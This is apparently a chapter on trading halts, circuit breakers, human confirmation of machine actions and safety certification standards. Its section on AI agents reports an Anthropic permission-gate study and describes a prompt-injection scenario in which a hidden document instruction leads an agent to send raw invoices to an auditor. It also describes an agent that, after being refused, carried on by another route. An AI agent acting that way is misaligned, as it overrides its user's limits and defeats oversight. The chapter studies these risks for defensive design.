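The system had its worst day on August 24, 2015, while it was still a pilot, when American share prices fell sharply as the market opened. There were 1,278 halts that day, according to an SEC research note cited in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. That is about 30 times the daily average for 2025. Exchange-traded products accounted for 1,058 of the halts, spread over 327 products, or about three halts each on average. The other 220 were mainly in company shares.

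Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces part of the note. In the minutes after the opening, trading in exchange-traded products was five to nine times its normal volume, while the number of shares offered or sought near the current price was down by more than 90%. There were many sellers and very few buyers. The New York Stock Exchange, which still opened some stocks partly by hand, had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35, five minutes into the day. Traders who wanted to know what a fund was worth therefore had no current prices for much of what it owned.

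Late openings were only part of the cause. InvestmentNews reports that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile, although every Nasdaq share opened on time. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) tested several explanations on 926 exchange-traded funds. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. Funds with the largest drop in available orders were five times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. The strongest predictor was how closely a fund normally followed the S&P 500, with a 21-fold difference in the likelihood of a pause. Funds that resembled one another tended to halt together, much as machines with the same software may all fail on the same unfamiliar animal.

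The software correctly flagged these price moves as extraordinary, but many of the halts interrupted a recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, reports the SEC's finding that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. The bands treat rises and falls alike. Suppose a fund worth $50 drops to $35 because buyers have withdrawn. It has to rise 43% to return to its proper price, and with a 10% band that rise could trigger several halts.

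A separate rule that automatically halts the entire market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% did not take effect. The largest fund that tracks the index was down 7.8% at its lowest, but the official index fell only 5.2%. Its publisher was still using Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange. With current prices, the index would probably have fallen at least 7%. The missed halt may have done no harm, because the fund was back above its opening price by 9:40.

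### Correcting the settings

Before Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), the exchanges used simpler circuit breakers, introduced in June 2010, which paused a share if it traded 10% away from its price in the previous five minutes. A single mistaken trade could trigger a pause, but only after the trade had taken place. LULD, which began replacing these breakers in April 2013, responds to the prices buyers and sellers quote, so it can stop such a trade before it happens. Pauses in Tier 1 fell from 0.44 a day under the old breakers to 0.21 in 2014, while pauses in Tier 2 rose from 0.49 a day to 29.

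Much of that increase seems to have come from poor reference prices at the opening. If a share didn't trade when the market opened, the software used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer as its first reference price. For example, a rarely traded share might close at $12 and have only an $11 bid and a $29 offer the next morning, making the reference price $20. At the time, the opening band for such a share extended 20% either side of the reference price, from $16 to $24, so the software would have treated a normal offer at $12 as a collapse in price.

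Amendment 10 to the plan, which the SEC approved in April 2016, replaced the midpoint with the previous day's closing price. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses became more than 75% less frequent, even though the exchanges had not widened the bands. The reduction was largest in Tier 2 and in the first 30 minutes of the day, as one would expect if the midpoints had been the problem. As when a rock blocked a Felixer's bottom sensor, the fault was in the classifier's input. Wider bands would have hidden that fault and let through more bad trades.

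After August 24 the exchanges also changed how a pause ends. Previously, if the listing exchange had not reopened a share after ten minutes, other markets could resume trading without it. Since November 2017 they have had to wait for the listing exchange's auction. If that exchange cannot match the orders within the permitted price range, it extends the auction and widens the range. The aim is to find a realistic price the first time, so that trading in the share does not pause again immediately. By 2019 the exchanges had reported smooth reopenings, including during a volatile spell in February 2018, but there had not yet been another day like August 24 to test the change.

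The hardest decision was how wide to make the bands. The SEC explained in its 2019 order that investors may trade at absurd prices if the bands are too wide, but that bands that are too narrow cause pauses that keep the market from finding the right price. At the time, the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the trading day. When they narrowed at 9:45, shares hit the new limits even if their prices had barely moved. In 2014, 36% of all Tier 2 pauses occurred in the five minutes after 9:45.

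The exchanges proposed using the narrower bands from the start of the day. Their historical data suggested that this could quadruple limit states and pauses at the opening for ordinary shares, but they predicted that traders would adjust their quotes. The SEC agreed that testing this prediction in advance was impractical, approved the change and asked for an analysis afterwards. In 2025, the first 15 minutes of trading had 17% of all pauses, compared with 24% of Tier 2 pauses in 2014. The recent figures do not show the possible surge, though other changes since then may have contributed.

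The SEC made the plan permanent in the same order, six years after the plan began. The exchanges must publish quarterly statistics and an annual assessment, and analyze any major market event if the SEC asks. Testing a rule on the real market for six years is reasonable when a mistaken halt stops trading for five minutes, but it would be irresponsible to tune a Patriot battery that way because a mistaken launch can't be undone.

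### Bands without pauses at night

American exchanges scheduled overnight trading to begin at 9 p.m. on Sunday, December 6, 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary rules for price limits from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The exchange that lists a share bases the limits on two prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower price, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $25 and rises to $28 by 7:45 p.m., it can trade overnight at anything from $20 to $33.60.

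These limits stay fixed all night, and reaching one does not trigger an automatic pause. The listing exchange can still halt a share at its discretion, for example if orders keep arriving outside the limits, but the halt then lasts for the rest of the night. The SEC reasons that trading should resume when there are more buyers and sellers. In the second quarter of 2026, overnight trading through brokers and banks made up only 0.8% of all trading. A five-minute pause at 3 a.m. might end in an auction with few participants. The exchanges will study how the temporary rules work and then propose replacements.

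### Do pauses calm the market?

Researchers have trouble measuring how a trading pause affects later price swings, because exchanges pause shares when prices are already turbulent. If the price swings wildly afterwards, the cause could be the pause or the news that led to it. The best comparison would be with an equally turbulent share that kept trading, but no such share exists if the exchange's rule pauses all of them.

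The studies that Moise and Flaherty review have mixed results. Lee and colleagues (1994) found that pauses increased volatility. Corwin and Lipson (2000) found that traders use a pause to cancel outdated orders and enter new ones, but that the gap between buying and selling prices is wide just after trading resumes. Christie and colleagues (2002) found that volatility and trading costs on Nasdaq were higher after five-minute halts than after halts that lasted until the next morning. Five minutes may be too little time for traders to digest important news, but the two groups of halts may also have followed different kinds of news.

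A trading halt in one share can also disturb others. Jiang and colleagues (2009) found that when an exchange halts one security, trading volume rises and the gap between buying and selling prices widens in related ones. This matters on a day like August 24, when trading stopped and restarted in hundreds of similar funds within minutes of each other.

The evidence that price limits prevent extreme prices is better, at least in the United States. Brogaard and Roshak (2016) found fewer extreme price moves after the circuit breakers of 2010 were introduced, but prices also reflected information less well. SEC economists found some evidence, depending on the method, that LULD further reduced brief bursts of extreme volatility. In Tokyo, however, Kim and Rhee (1997) found that the exchange's daily price limits did not reduce volatility and pushed some trading into the following day. But Tokyo's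 limits stayed fixed all day, whereas the LULD band follows the price. Together, the studies support the band more than the pause. The band directly protects traders who would have lost money by trading at an absurd price, while a pause helps only if traders use the time well.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

The prospect of a halt can also cause the panic that halts are supposed to stop. Investors who expect trading to close may hurry to sell while they still can, which pushes the price towards the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) examined October 27, 1997, when the whole American market halted. Traders traded faster as the halt became more likely, and many withdrew their orders once it began.

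China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day. On January 4, the first trading day, the index fell 5%, and soon after trading resumed the decline reached 7% and the market closed. The same thing happened on January 7 within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

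China's two triggers were only about two percentage points apart. After the first halt, investors knew that another fall of that size would stop them from selling until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a good reason to do it at once. The American market-wide triggers are falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, which leaves six points between the first and the second. China's second halt also lasted so long that a false alarm would do harm. Draus and van Achter argued in 2016 that badly chosen triggers had caused runs in both countries, and that a breaker based on price alone cannot distinguish panic from a legitimate need to sell.

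Two bad days are limited evidence, and the circuit breaker was not the only cause of the sell-off, since Chinese shares kept falling for much of January after it was removed. But investors had an obvious incentive to rush to sell before a halt, and a designer could have predicted this before the rule took effect.

### Undoing trades afterwards

Exchanges can also cancel trades after they happen. During the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, the prices of many shares collapsed and recovered within minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator, FINRA, agreed to cancel all of these trades under their rules on clearly erroneous trades.

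The cut-off was arbitrary for people near it. Someone who sold a $25 share for $10 got it back, while someone who sold the same share for $10.50 did not. Canceling a trade can also hurt the buyer. Suppose a trader buys at $10 during the crash and resells at $15. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader still owes the new buyer a share and may have to pay $25 for it, turning a $5 profit into a $10 loss. Traders who fear this may stay away during a crash, when buyers are most needed.

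One argument for the price bands is that preventing a bad trade avoids these problems. Their effect on cancellations is less clear. The exchanges reported a decrease, but Moise and Flaherty found no reduction compared with the older circuit breakers. The exchanges counted several cancellations in one stock on one day as a single event, while Moise and Flaherty counted every cancelled trade, including some that were not erroneous. Moise and Flaherty's data also predated Amendment 10. The bands were sometimes wider than the limits for a clearly erroneous trade, so a trade could be allowed and later cancelled. One group that commented on the 2019 order wanted the SEC to consider letting every trade inside the bands stand, so that traders would know whether a trade was final.

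### What a halt cannot give back

A trading halt does not reverse trades that have already been made. Some investors leave standing instructions to sell if a price drops below a certain level, often to limit their losses. In a liquidity gap, such an instruction can sell a fund worth $50 for $35 moments before a halt begins. Theodore Feight, a financial adviser, said his clients lost $5.5 million this way within three minutes of the opening on August 24, 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF providers scramble to put Aug. 24 'flash crash' in rearview mirror*. A halt also does not undo mistaken sales, such as those a Citigroup trader made in 2022.

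A halt also takes away trading time that cannot be restored, which matters more to some investors than to others. A long-term investor will hardly notice. But a trader who has bought a fund and sold the shares it holds, expecting the two positions to balance, is exposed to losses if the fund stops trading while the shares keep moving. InvestmentNews reports that the halts of August 24 were blamed for some of the extreme prices, because the firms that normally buy and sell funds could not tell what the funds were worth and pulled back from trading. A single needless halt costs investors very little, but hundreds at once, in funds whose prices traders use to value other funds, can cause losses that no later auction will reverse.

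## What human confirmation adds

Human confirmation gives a person the chance to stop a machine's mistake before it does harm, as when a researcher approves COTSbot's injections or a rescuer presses a defibrillator's button. It helps less the more often the person approves the mistake anyway. In experiments, people have approved between about a quarter and nine tenths of mistaken or dangerous proposals.

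### The arithmetic of a second check

Let *q* be the machine's false positive rate and *a* the chance that the person approves a proposal that is mistaken. With confirmation, the rate of wrongful actions is:

wrongful action rate = *q* × *a*

Suppose that the trap that flags 90 cats and 99 other animals a year waited for a ranger to check each photograph before acting. If the ranger rejects 90% of the mistakes, *a* is 0.1 and the trap poisons about 10 harmless animals a year instead of 99. Rejecting only half of the mistakes would still leave about 50 poisoned. The ranger will probably reject some cats as well. If the ranger rejects 10% of them, the trap kills 81 cats instead of 90. With 90% of the mistakes and 10% of the cats rejected, the trap's positive predictive value rises from 48% to 89%.

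Testing the ranger on ordinary photographs would give too good a value for *a*, because the ranger's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, and many of those are hard for people too. Suppose half of the trap's mistakes are clear pictures of wallabies, of which the ranger rejects 99%, and half are blurred shapes in the rain, of which the ranger rejects 10%. Overall the ranger rejects about 55%, so about 45 of every 100 harmless animals that the trap misidentifies still die. If engineers then stop the software from mistaking clear wallabies for cats, the machine makes half as many mistakes, but the number of deaths hardly changes, because the ranger was already catching nearly all of the mistakes they fixed.

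### Automation bias

People also judge a case differently once a machine has given its answer. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking carefully. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, gives the standard definition, which includes both errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone overlooks a problem because the machine did not point it out.

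*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews some of the clearest evidence, which comes from medicine. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

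The experiment does not show how large the effect is in a hospital, because the AI system was fictional, no patient's health depended on the answers, and real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. *Black Box Warning* cites a study closer to practice, in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. They therefore overruled about three quarters of the mistakes, which is good by the standards of this research but well short of a tenfold improvement.

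Errors of omission can be as serious. A person who relies on a machine for warnings may look less carefully when it gives none. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers read the same kind of images with and without an AI system's prompts. On cancers that the system had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Training has not removed automation bias. In one trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who received good ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, some measures can reduce automation bias but none reliably removes it, and heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make it more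 likely. Air-defence crews often work under all three conditions.

### Rare mistakes are easy to miss

A good classifier seldom makes mistakes, which makes them harder for a human checker to catch. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

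Approving proposals is a different task from searching images, but the miss rates from search can illustrate what could happen. Suppose engineers cut the share of mistaken proposals from 50% to 1%, a 50-fold reduction, while the checker's miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Wrongful actions would fall from 3.5% of proposals to 0.3%, only about a 12-fold reduction. The combined system would still be much safer, but the person would contribute less to its safety.

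*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group later tried seven ways of reducing these misses. Making people answer more slowly and having two people search together did not help. The one method that worked was to insert short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also made them raise more false alarms.

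### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic tested human confirmation for AI agents and published the results in August 2026. Through a research vendor, the company paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code, its programming agent, in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything harmful. Anthropic also gave the commands to the classifier in its permission gate.

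| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89.0%. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so adding the testers would have prevented only six more. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. They probably caught fewer because some of the commands that the classifier missed also looked harmless to them.

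The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 5%, confirmation provides almost no protection. Fatigue or habit may explain the decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

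The test could be unfair to people. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and a programmer who has spent a month on some files is more likely to notice a command that deletes them. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped in the same test, and a gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The company was also comparing its own product with the alternative, in an announcement that the product would become the default. Only an enormous bias could explain the gap between 14% and 89%, but the 14% is a poor estimate of how real users behave on their own work.

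Anthropic's data on real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because an AI model graded the sessions and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

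Users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a job. Neither rate measures how well people spot dangerous actions. Most commands are safe, so even a perfect checker would approve nearly all of them, and a user may reject a safe plan because they want something else. Still, the difference suggests that people do consider the decision when it covers the whole job and they can see what they are agreeing to.

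### Better prompts and better results

People did much better in two smaller experiments with AI agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action rejected 59.6% of the unrequested ones. They seem to have considered what was at stake, since 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% allowed a public post saying the user was travelling. Some may have been happy with the extra help, so an approval was not necessarily a mistake.

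Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether more information would help. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A hidden instruction in a document leads the agent to copy raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself is suspicious.

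With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests like this one. When they could also see the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, they approved 32.5%. A fourth version added a sentence explaining what the action would do, given the earlier steps, and unsafe approvals fell to 24.2%. Each group had only 20 people, so the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, but the benefit of the extra information is clearer. However, with the fullest version, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

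The formula makes it possible to compare these results:

| Who was checking | Mistaken or unsafe proposals rejected | Wrongful actions divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.05 |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | 1.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 45% | 1.8 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% | 2.5 |
| Clinicians checking ECG diagnoses | 75% | 4 |
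| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 75.8% | 4.1 |

The tasks were too different for a strict ranking, but none of the groups achieved a tenfold reduction.

Outside the laboratory, many people stop checking agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

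### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London intended to sell $58 million of European shares and nearly sold thousands of times as much. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated. The software flagged the trader's mistake but left most of the decision to the trader, through a confirmation prompt.

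According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created a $444 billion order across 349 stocks. The trader then checked one figure on the screen, which should have shown the order's value. Because a data feed was down, the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign.

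At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode the rest, which were soft blocks, with one click and without reading to the end of the list. A second pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

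The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order regardless of what the trader thought, and other automatic controls blocked or suspended more of it. By the time the trader cancelled the order at 9:10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and several European indices had fallen sharply for a short time. The firm lost $48 million. A second look by a colleague might have helped, but the team covering the monitoring desk that morning did not act on 284 alerts about the orders.

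The trader finally discovered the mistake through a separate system that measured the desk's overall risk. Looking at it at 9:07, the trader saw a large and growing position in the wrong direction and went back to find out why.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. Both criticized the pop-up and concluded that a hard limit on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013. The London desk added one of $4 billion within two weeks of the incident. A limit that high would never block a $58 million trade, so it would stop almost no legitimate orders. Asking a person to confirm makes more sense for orders that are unusual but might be genuine.

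### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act (European Commission, official text as amended in July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

None of this sets a general rule that a person must approve each action. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy, and a provider might meet the duty with a stop button and good monitoring. The article also sets no minimum for how many mistakes the overseer should catch. Its requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias is weak, because trained doctors who had studied AI were still misled.

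The article does require confirmation for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason given in the Act's recitals, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. The two checkers may work for the same organization, and one may be the system's operator.

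If each checker approves 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, only 9% get past both. But a false match usually happens because two people look alike, and both checkers compare the same two faces. If they always make the same mistakes, the second checker adds nothing and 30% get through. The law requires them to check separately, which at least stops one from just agreeing with the other. It also lets police, border, migration and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can deprive someone of their liberty, skip the two-person check where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

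These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes biometrics, must comply from December 2, 2027. AI built into products regulated by other EU safety laws has until August 2, 2028, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

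### Responsibility and blame

Some arguments for human confirmation do not depend on how many mistakes it catches. One is responsibility, since a person who approved an action can explain it and be held to account in court. Many people also believe, on grounds of dignity, that a decision to arrest or kill someone should come from a human being who understands what that means, even if a machine would make fewer errors. A third argument is that people should be able to contest decisions about them, which is easier when a person made the decision and can change it.

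These arguments matter more for some machines than for others. They matter little for a machine that kills weeds, because a weed is not owed an explanation. If a camera wrongly matches a man with a suspect, he can show his passport to an officer who has the power to release him, so human confirmation gives him a real chance to correct the error. The passengers of an airliner have no such chance, and contesting the decision afterwards can at most bring compensation for their families.

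Critics reply that confirmation can shift the blame to someone who had no real choice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, had about a minute to decide. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring a correct one. Under the EU rules, how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions will matter if the system does harm, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. A company could therefore add an approval button mainly to protect itself.

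The critics are right that when an operator approves nearly everything because there is no practical alternative, it is unfair to treat each approval as a considered decision. But the blame does not have to fall on the operator. The trader at Citigroup made the original error and clicked through the warnings, yet regulators fined the firm for designing its controls badly. The responsibility argument supports confirmation only where the operator can make a difference. Elsewhere, it is better to hold responsible the people who chose the threshold and designed the prompt.

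### When confirmation works

A person is more likely to catch a mistake when there are few prompts. The system can do harmless things without asking, and a hard limit can forbid the things it should never do, so that only doubtful cases reach a person. But reducing the number of prompts is not enough. In Yan's experiment, another group set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. They postponed most decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. The comparison is imperfect, because Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone, and its members saw only the prompts that their own rules produced.

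The person also needs enough time to check, and the action has to be one that can wait. Taking half a minute to check an email to an auditor is reasonable, but an operator with five seconds per drone does not have that long.

More time helps only if the person confirming has something new to look at. The most useful information comes from a separate source, such as the risk display that alerted the trader or the phone call to Customs and Border Protection that could have saved its drone.

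Finally, a refusal has to have an effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, quotes an interviewee who refused several requests from an agent, which then carried on by another route. The interviewee could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit. Employers can also discourage refusals, as Hegseth did when he told officials to record each denied counter-drone request as a risk.

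An organization can test its own arrangement by planting mistaken proposals among the real ones, with the action disconnected, as Anthropic did. By the rule of three, an operator who rejects 30 planted mistakes in a row has shown with 95% confidence that *a* is below about 10%, at least for mistakes of that kind. If the operator learns the result each time, the planted mistakes may also help the operator catch real ones, as bursts of frequent targets helped participants in Wolfe's experiments.

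## Certification: who sets the number and what must be shown

After a company measures how often its machine makes mistakes, somebody has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. The American Heart Association set a separate goal for each heart rhythm for defibrillators, and Australia's pesticide regulator capped the Felixer's false firings. Industrial safety engineers and aviation authorities start from permitted failure probabilities, while American car regulators rely on track tests. All of them have the most difficulty with a machine that works exactly as designed and still picks the wrong target.

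### Safety integrity levels

Chemical plants, railways and factories use electronic systems that stop equipment when something goes wrong, and IEC 61508 is the general standard for them. Such a system consists of sensors, a computer and a device that acts, such as a valve or a brake (Rausand, *Reliability of Safety Systems*). The standard defines four safety integrity levels, each of which limits how often a safety function may fail.

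| Level | Failures per occasion, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

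The plant's engineers work out which level they need by comparing the risk without the safety system to the risk they consider tolerable. Suppose a pipeline would burst from pressure once in ten years without the safety system, and the owner will tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The system has to cut the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in 500 emergencies, which is within level 2.

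Engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts, because measuring it directly would mean waiting for hundreds of emergencies. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through an example with three pressure sensors and two valves. The system acts if two of the sensors detect excess pressure, and either valve can stop the flow. Each valve develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 2.1 per million hours. If the valves are tested once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so a single valve would be out of action about 0.9% of the time. If the two valves' faults were independent, both would be out of action together about 1 time in 8,000. The example assumes that 10% of faults affect both valves at once, which raises the figure to about 1 in 950. Including failures of the sensors and the computer raises it to 1 in 777 for the whole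 system.

That calculation assumes the yearly test finds every fault. When the 61508 Association allows for tests that miss some of them, including 15% of the dangerous faults in the valves, the figure worsens to 1 in 295. Both results are within level 2, but only the first would satisfy the pipeline's owner. An inspector therefore needs to see the assumptions as well as the level.

### When a needless shutdown counts as safe

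IEC 61508 distinguishes dangerous failures, which can leave the safety system unable to act, from safe failures, which cannot. A needless shutdown counts as safe. This makes sense in a chemical plant, where stopping the process loses some production but can prevent an explosion. It makes less sense for an aircraft engine in flight, and for a Felixer trap the two labels would be the wrong way round. Anyone who applied the standard to the trap would have to define the safety function as blocking the shot, so that a fault that let it fire at a koala counted as dangerous and one that kept it from firing at a cat counted as safe.

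One of the standard's rules gives credit for needless shutdowns. It caps a device's level according to its safe failure fraction, the share of its failures that are safe or detected by the system's own checks. Per million hours, the valves in the example have 3.9 safe failures, 0.4 dangerous failures that the system detects and 2.1 that it does not, so the fraction is 67%. According to Rausand, a simple device with no backup can be rated up to level 2 at that fraction and level 3 at 90%. A valve with the same dangerous faults but almost five times as many needless closures would reach 90%, though it would still have to meet the failure probability for level 3. But a regulator who copied this rule for a machine that poisons or shoots things would be giving credit for wrongful actions.

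### When nothing has broken

The failure probabilities in these calculations cover random hardware faults, such as a valve that sticks. Rausand separates these from systematic failures, which have a definite cause in the design, the software or the way people use the system, and recur until somebody removes that cause. An article in the ILO Encyclopaedia, based on a draft of IEC 61508, lists incorrect or incomplete sensor inputs as a systematic cause. The standard deals with such causes mainly by requiring more careful methods of specifying, writing and checking the system for higher safety integrity levels, rather than a measured error rate.

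In Pedler and colleagues' desert trial, the older Felixers fired wrongly 11 times in 4,723 nights, or about once in 10,000 hours if the days are counted too. Even level 1 allows only one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A calculation based on the failure rates of the lasers and the computer would not have predicted most of these firings, because a kangaroo of the right height and speed can pass every test when all the parts are working. A valve's failure rate at one plant also predicts its rate at another fairly well, but a Felixer's error rate depends on how often animals such as Tasmanian devils walk past at a cat's pace, which varies from site to site.

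For cars, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate standard for this problem, ISO 21448. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines its goal as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These can be in the specification, if the designers never considered a situation, or in the performance, if the system handles it badly. The standard's 2019 predecessor, as described in iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, was meant for functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms. It excluded faults covered by ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508. For example, ISO 26262 covers a broken camera cable, while ISO 21448 covers a system that classifies a cyclist painted on the side of a van as a real one even though its camera is working.

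Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They correct the known hazards or keep the car away from them, then look for unknown ones through simulation and road tests. The rule of three gives a rough limit on how common the remaining unknown hazards are. If test cars drive three million miles without meeting a new hazardous situation, such situations probably occur less than once in a million miles, at least on similar roads in similar weather. The standard sets no such figure, so the maker chooses an acceptable level of risk and has to justify it. A maker under time pressure could choose a lenient one.

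### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation authorities tie the permitted probability of a failure to its severity. Section 25.1309 of the American rules for large airliners requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from any single failure. The Federal Aviation Administration gives the figures in its guidance rather than in the section itself.

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
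|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | At most 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | At most 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | At most 1 in a billion |

European guidance explains where the last figure came from. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in ten million hours from all systems together. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them. The hundred was a round guess, so the limit is better understood as a design target than as a measurement of what passengers will accept.

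Testing a whole aircraft for three billion hours is impossible, so the maker has to argue from the design. If two independent channels can each do the same job, and each fails once in 32,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in a billion. The maker can test a single channel, because 11 units can complete the required 96,000 hours without a failure in one year. The maker must also show that the channels are independent, so engineers look for anything that could disable both at once, such as a shared power supply, a fire in one compartment or the same maintenance mistake.

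This argument fits software badly, for the reasons Littlewood and Strigini gave. Under the industry standard DO-178C, developers must check a program more thoroughly, and more of the checking must be independent, if an error would have more severe consequences. The authorities do not ask for the probability of a programming error.

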